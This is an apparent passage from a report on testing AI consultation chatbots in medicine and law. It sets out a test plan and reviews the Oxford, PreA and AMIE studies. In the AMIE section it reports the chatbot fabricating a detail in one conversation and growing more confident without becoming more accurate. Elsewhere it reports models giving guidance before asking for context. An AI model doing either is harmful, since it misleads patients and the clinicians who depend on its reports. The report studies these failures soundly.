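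TeleMedBench's judges assess the conversation without seeing facts that the patient never disclosed, so they can't credit the system with knowing them. A model from a second company has to confirm the most serious accusations, such as that the system invented a fact about the patient.

### A test plan for a clinic or legal-aid office

1. **Write the cases.** Take about 80 from closed files, including 40 with an emergency or a close deadline. Cover every branch of the checklist, and include cases in which the right result is a referral. A second professional checks the answer to each case and marks the facts that decide it.
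2. **Divide them.** Use 20 cases to find and fix faults. Lock away the other 60, including 30 of the emergencies, for the final test.
3. **Prepare the users.** Have a model from a different maker play each case in three ways: cooperative, vague and reluctant. Give some users a wrong date to correct later, a question of their own, or a reassuring excuse for a dangerous symptom.
4. **Set the pass marks before the first run.** Allow no missed red flags, and set limits for false alarms and for answers given without sufficient facts. Even a system that misses none of 30 different emergencies could still miss up to about 10% of such cases in the long run.
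5. **Run every conversation three times.** A system that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. The final test then has 540 conversations, but repeats of a case don't count as new cases.
6. **Check the judges.** Let a program count what it can and two models from other makers grade the rest. A doctor or lawyer reads every emergency case that failed, every case on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of 50 others without seeing the scores.
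7. **Let people play the users.** Staff who did not build the system act out 20 of the cases, typing as a worried patient or tenant would. Google's team likewise used both AI patients and professional actors for its video version of AMIE, according to *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026). If this turns up a new kind of failure, the office adds it to the cases and repeats the test before inviting any real user.

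## What trials with real people have found

The PreA trial in China and Google's AMIE study in Boston tested chatbots that lead the consultation, interviewing patients before an appointment. At Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues instead gave members of the public a chatbot and let them ask it whatever they liked. Their trial shows what happens when nobody leads the consultation, and it also compared real users with simulated ones.

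| | Oxford | PreA | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,298 adults acting out written cases | 2,069 patients about to see a specialist | 98 patients with appointments at one clinic |
| Who led the conversation | The user | The chatbot | The chatbot |
| Comparison group | People using their usual sources | Patients without the chatbot | None |
| Main measures | Right condition, right level of care | Length of the consultation, ratings | Safety stops, ratings |
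| Doctor's part | None | Saw the patient afterwards | Watched every chat live |

### When the user leads

For the Oxford trial, doctors wrote ten short medical stories and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Bean and colleagues randomly divided 1,298 people in Britain into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine. Everyone had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person in the story should do.

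| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole story | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, and they did worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one correctly were about 1.8 times as high.

On their own, the models nearly always recognised the condition, but Llama 3 chose the right level of care only 48.8% of the time and GPT-4o only 64.7%. Even a perfect conversation would therefore have directed many people to the wrong level of care.

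Part of the loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues looked closely at 30 conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the relevant information. One participant with the gallstone story described bad stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway, but not where the pain was. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

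Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, about twice as often as the participants' final answers did. On average they named about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of those were right, so laypeople had to choose between suggestions without knowing how to tell which were correct. The replies were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

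EMJ's *AI Medical Assistants Fail due to User Misinterpretation* blames users in its headline, which seems unfair. The participants did overlook good suggestions, but a doctor who heard about stomach pain would have asked where it was.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model given the same stories and instructions. These simulated users named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI in primary care* that such simulations did not reliably predict the results with people. A clinic that tests its system only on simulated patients should expect worse results with real ones, and can't work out how much worse by subtracting a fixed amount. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the lead researchers want chatbots to be tested on "diverse, real users" in something like the trials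 required for new medicines.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge and write better. But the 2024 models could already name the condition when given the whole story, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Newer models also still tend to answer before asking questions. Handler and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave specific guidance on most questions that lacked context. Newer models might close some of the gap by asking more questions and giving one clear recommendation, but the trial would have to be repeated with them to measure how much.

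The participants weren't ill, either. A real patient can press on the sore place and report what happens, which nobody can do with a written story, but may also be frightened, in pain or anxious to hear that nothing is wrong. It is hard to guess whether these differences would make the results better or worse overall.

The trial gives more evidence of the problem than of whether guided consultation would fix it, because the chatbots had no checklist, no rule for when to stop asking questions and no fixed way of giving the result. A checklist could have made the chatbot ask where the pain was, but it would not have helped the people who were given the right answer and overlooked it. For them, how the system presents its advice matters as much as what it asks.

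### Histories before a specialist visit in China

PreA interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist to read. Its trial, reported in *Nature Medicine*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. The 111 specialists came from 24 disciplines at two medical centres.

| | With PreA, no staff help | Without PreA |
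|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctors' rating of how well care was coordinated | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of how easy it was to communicate | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Patients who used PreA alone did about as well as those who had help from staff. This is encouraging for busy hospitals, because a chatbot saves little staff time if someone has to help every patient use it.

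Saving 1.27 minutes per patient would give a specialist who sees 50 patients in a day about an extra hour. This figure includes only the doctor's time. Patients spent extra time answering PreA's questions, though they may have been in a waiting room anyway.

The trial assigned patients at random, so unlike the Boston study, it can show that PreA shortened consultations. It is less clear whether the shorter consultations were better. A doctor who already has the history can skip routine questions, but one who trusts a neat report may also skip a question that would have revealed a mistake in it. The ratings are also weakened because the specialists could tell which patients had used PreA, since those patients came with a report, and patients without one were likely to get a low score for coordination.

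The time saved also depends on the setting. A prepared history replaces a large part of a four-minute consultation. In a clinic with longer appointments, the doctor might use the time to talk about treatment, and the visit would be no shorter. The doctors in Boston similarly told Brodeur and colleagues that they could build rapport sooner and spend more of the visit on advice.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

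Brodeur and colleagues ran their study from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their preprint appeared in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Patients with an urgent but non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointment.

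AMIE led each conversation through its five phases (intake, history taking, diagnostic validation, assessment and wrap-up), following separate instructions for each. It wrote its questions as it went, based on its working diagnoses and the facts still missing. It also gave some patients possible next steps to discuss with the doctor, and sometimes revised its assessment while answering patients' final questions.

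AMIE's internal state included the patient summary, the ranked diagnoses, the information still missing, and a draft plan for tests and treatment. The patient's doctor received the conversation and a summary before the visit. Neither the doctor nor the patient saw the draft plan, which the researchers kept for later comparison.

The patient shared their screen on a video call while a supervising doctor watched with camera and microphone off. After the chat, this doctor answered the patient's questions and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor or nurse practitioner then saw the patient at the appointment.

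After 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because a shortage of computing power had made it slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results come from two models, both of which Google has since replaced.

### Who took part

The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. Researchers got consent by telephone from 140 eligible patients. Of these, 114 signed the form and started a session, and 100 finished. Of the 14 who didn't finish, seven had technical trouble or departed from the study's procedure, five had to stop because the system failed, and two turned out to be ineligible. Two of the 100 then missed their appointment, one because the symptoms had gone, which left 98 for the analysis.

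Some of the people who most need a safe consultation could not take part:

- **People with emergencies.** Clinic staff had already judged that every patient could wait for an appointment.
- **Pregnant patients.** The hospital's ethics board required their exclusion.
- **People with mental health complaints.** Nobody had tested AMIE on these, even in simulation.
- **People who had only a phone.** The screen-sharing needed a laptop or desktop computer.

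Participants also had to be existing patients with a single complaint, an account on the clinic's website and English as their main language. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients. Of the participants, 39% gave their age as 50 or over, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent-care visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe.

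For both ineligible patients, the clinic's records gave an ordinary reason for the visit, but once the chat began, one wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. A system that excludes certain problems therefore has to keep checking for them during the conversation, even when a clinic that knows its patients has screened them at booking.

### What zero safety stops can establish

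In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), supervisors had orders to stop a chat for any of four reasons: a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress caused by the chatbot, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end the session. They stopped none of the 100 conversations.

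The true rate could still be above zero. If 3% of such conversations needed a stop in the long run, the chance that 100 in a row would pass without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| True share of chats that need a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 chats |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A rate of 5% is very unlikely given these results, but a rate of 1% would produce a clean study more than a third of the time. The usual cut-off is the rate p at which 100 clean conversations would have only a 5% chance:

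(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.95%

The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the rate of an event that has not been observed by dividing 3 by the number of cases. At a rate of 2.95%, the 1,452 urgent-care visits in those months would have led to about 43 stops. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The calculation applies only to patients like those in the study. None of them needed emergency care, so the study doesn't show how often AMIE would recognise a heart attack.

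Supervisors could also take milder steps than stopping a consultation. The preprint lists three occasions on which they spoke to the patient. One supervisor asked more about the symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it said that an operation was still to come, though the patient had already had it. Two of the three remarks thus concerned possible emergencies, where an omission by an unsupervised chatbot would be most dangerous.

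The *Lancet* version has a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that supervisors added clinical information in five interactions and that AMIE made something up in one conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Six out of 98 is about 6%, and with a sample this small the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 13%. Some additions may have been minor, but this rate is a better guide than the count of zero to how much work a supervisor would have.

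One of the patients' doctors later rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. The supervisor had let that chat continue, and the diagnosis may have been reasonable to consider. But a list of possible diagnoses that is useful to a doctor can frighten a patient, who has to wait up to five days to discuss it. Guardrailed AMIE, which leaves the advice to a doctor, would have avoided this.

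### Whether the diagnoses were right

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 73 (75%), and in the top seven in 88 (90%).

The final diagnoses used to judge AMIE are less certain than these figures suggest. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the complaint went away by itself. The doctor at the appointment might also have read AMIE's list first and been influenced by it, which would make the two agree more often. AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, so such influence can't explain most of the result.

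Independent doctors also compared AMIE's work with that of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which was which. Three doctors rated each case, and the table uses the middle rating.

| Number of cases out of 98 | AMIE better | Equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 13 | 67 | 18 |
| Plan for tests, treatment and follow-up | 25 | 47 | 26 |

AMIE and the clinicians performed about equally well overall, and the raters found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate their plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE could not examine patients or see their medical records, so it had reason to consider more possible diagnoses, which usually means more tests. A clinician who can examine the abdomen or check a recent blood test can often rule out several diagnoses at once.

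The comparison was uneven in other ways. The clinicians could examine the patient and also had AMIE's summary. On the other hand, the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually the clinicians', to match the shorter one so that length would not reveal the source. This only partly worked. Raters guessed at the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

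Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so their safety rating is only an opinion of the plans as written. A trial would have to carry them out under supervision to find out how patients fare.

### Confidence that rose either way

AMIE recorded its list of diagnoses and their probabilities at every turn, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow its reasoning. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether it ended up right or wrong, and neither its confidence nor its entropy was related to accuracy.

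After the first turn, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was already much more accurate in the conversations that ended well than in the unsuccessful ones, and further questions improved it. In the unsuccessful conversations, further questions made AMIE more confident but no more accurate. A second model graded each turn with access to the final diagnosis, so small differences mean little, but the pattern resembles premature closure in doctors, who settle on a diagnosis too early, and the anchoring that Laban and colleagues saw in models that answered too early.

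Some of these cases may have been harder, with an answer that no question could have revealed. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that showing doctors the model's reasoning would improve their diagnoses.

### What doctors and patients made of it

AMIE can help a doctor prepare only if the doctor reads what it wrote. Clinicians returned a questionnaire for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those 60 they hadn't had a chance to look at the chat or the summary. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some doctors complained that the material reached them outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to go over the same patient twice.

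In the 44 visits where the clinician had read it, the replies were favourable:

- In 33 (75%), it had helped them prepare.
- In 64%, they trusted the information.
- In 57%, it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit.

Across all 98 visits, clinicians are known to have read AMIE's work in 45% and found it helpful in 34%. The true shares are probably higher, since some clinicians who didn't return the questionnaire must also have read AMIE's work. Clinicians who liked AMIE may also have been more willing to respond.

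In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most participants compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They said the visit had shifted from collecting facts to checking them and that patients arrived with a clearer story. Supervisors judged AMIE's skill similarly but worried that it might encourage health anxiety and that doctors might anchor on its list.

The doctors who rated the conversations found few gaps in the histories AMIE took. They marked it down for its questions about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medicines in one. In 43 cases they judged it acceptable that AMIE had not covered family history. This is more lenient than scoring against a checklist would be, which suggests that anyone writing a checklist should consider which items a good doctor would skip for a given complaint.

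Patients also liked the conversations, though less than the doctors who read them did. They found AMIE polite and easy to understand, and their attitude to AI in general improved and was still better after the appointment. But fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors in Google's earlier studies consistently gave higher trust ratings. Simulations probably overstate trust because actors have no real medical secrets to protect.

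Even the good ratings need some caution. Patients rated the conversation only after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors, so they were partly rating a conversation with a doctor. They also knew someone was watching, and were paid $25, later raised to $50, for taking part. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without such supervision. Google's parent company paid for the study, and she asked for larger, independent studies comparing these tools with current care.

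In the published version, the researchers say the evidence does not yet support using AMIE on its own for diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. The study had no comparison group, so it also can't show that AMIE saved time or improved anyone's health. Having a supervisor watch every chat and then talk to the patient probably takes more of a doctor's time than AMIE saves, so a clinic would first have to find out how much supervision it can safely remove.

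### Field evidence in law

The evidence from legal services used by the public is much more limited. Kuk and Harasta analysed what people typed into the Czech web form but not how their problems turned out. Steenhuis and Westermann opened their eligibility tool to Missouri tenants but published no outcomes for them. The only evidence for the Chinese assistant with multiple-choice questions is users' ratings.

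None of these projects assigned people at random to a chatbot or the usual service, and none followed their cases to the end, so they can't show that a guided consultation helps anyone keep their home.

A trial could measure the effects of legal chatbots more directly than those of medical ones, because courts record much of what matters. For tenants facing eviction, it could count how many filed a reply before the deadline, came to the hearing and were still in their home six months later. Judging the advice itself would take longer, because the result of a case doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. A tenant who got bad advice can still win if the landlord doesn't appear.

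A large legal-aid service could recruit enough tenants for a trial. If half of tenants normally reply in time and the chatbot raised that to 60%, a trial with about 390 tenants in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The calculation used for AMIE's safety stops also applies to rare disasters, such as a tenant missing a hearing because the chatbot misread a date. If none occurred in 390 consultations, the true rate could still be almost 0.8%, or about one tenant in 130.

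Most offices can't serve every tenant, which makes it easier to defend a trial that withholds help from half of them. An office could offer the chatbot by lottery to some of the tenants it has no lawyer for, and have staff read each summary the same day so that a deadline doesn't pass unnoticed.
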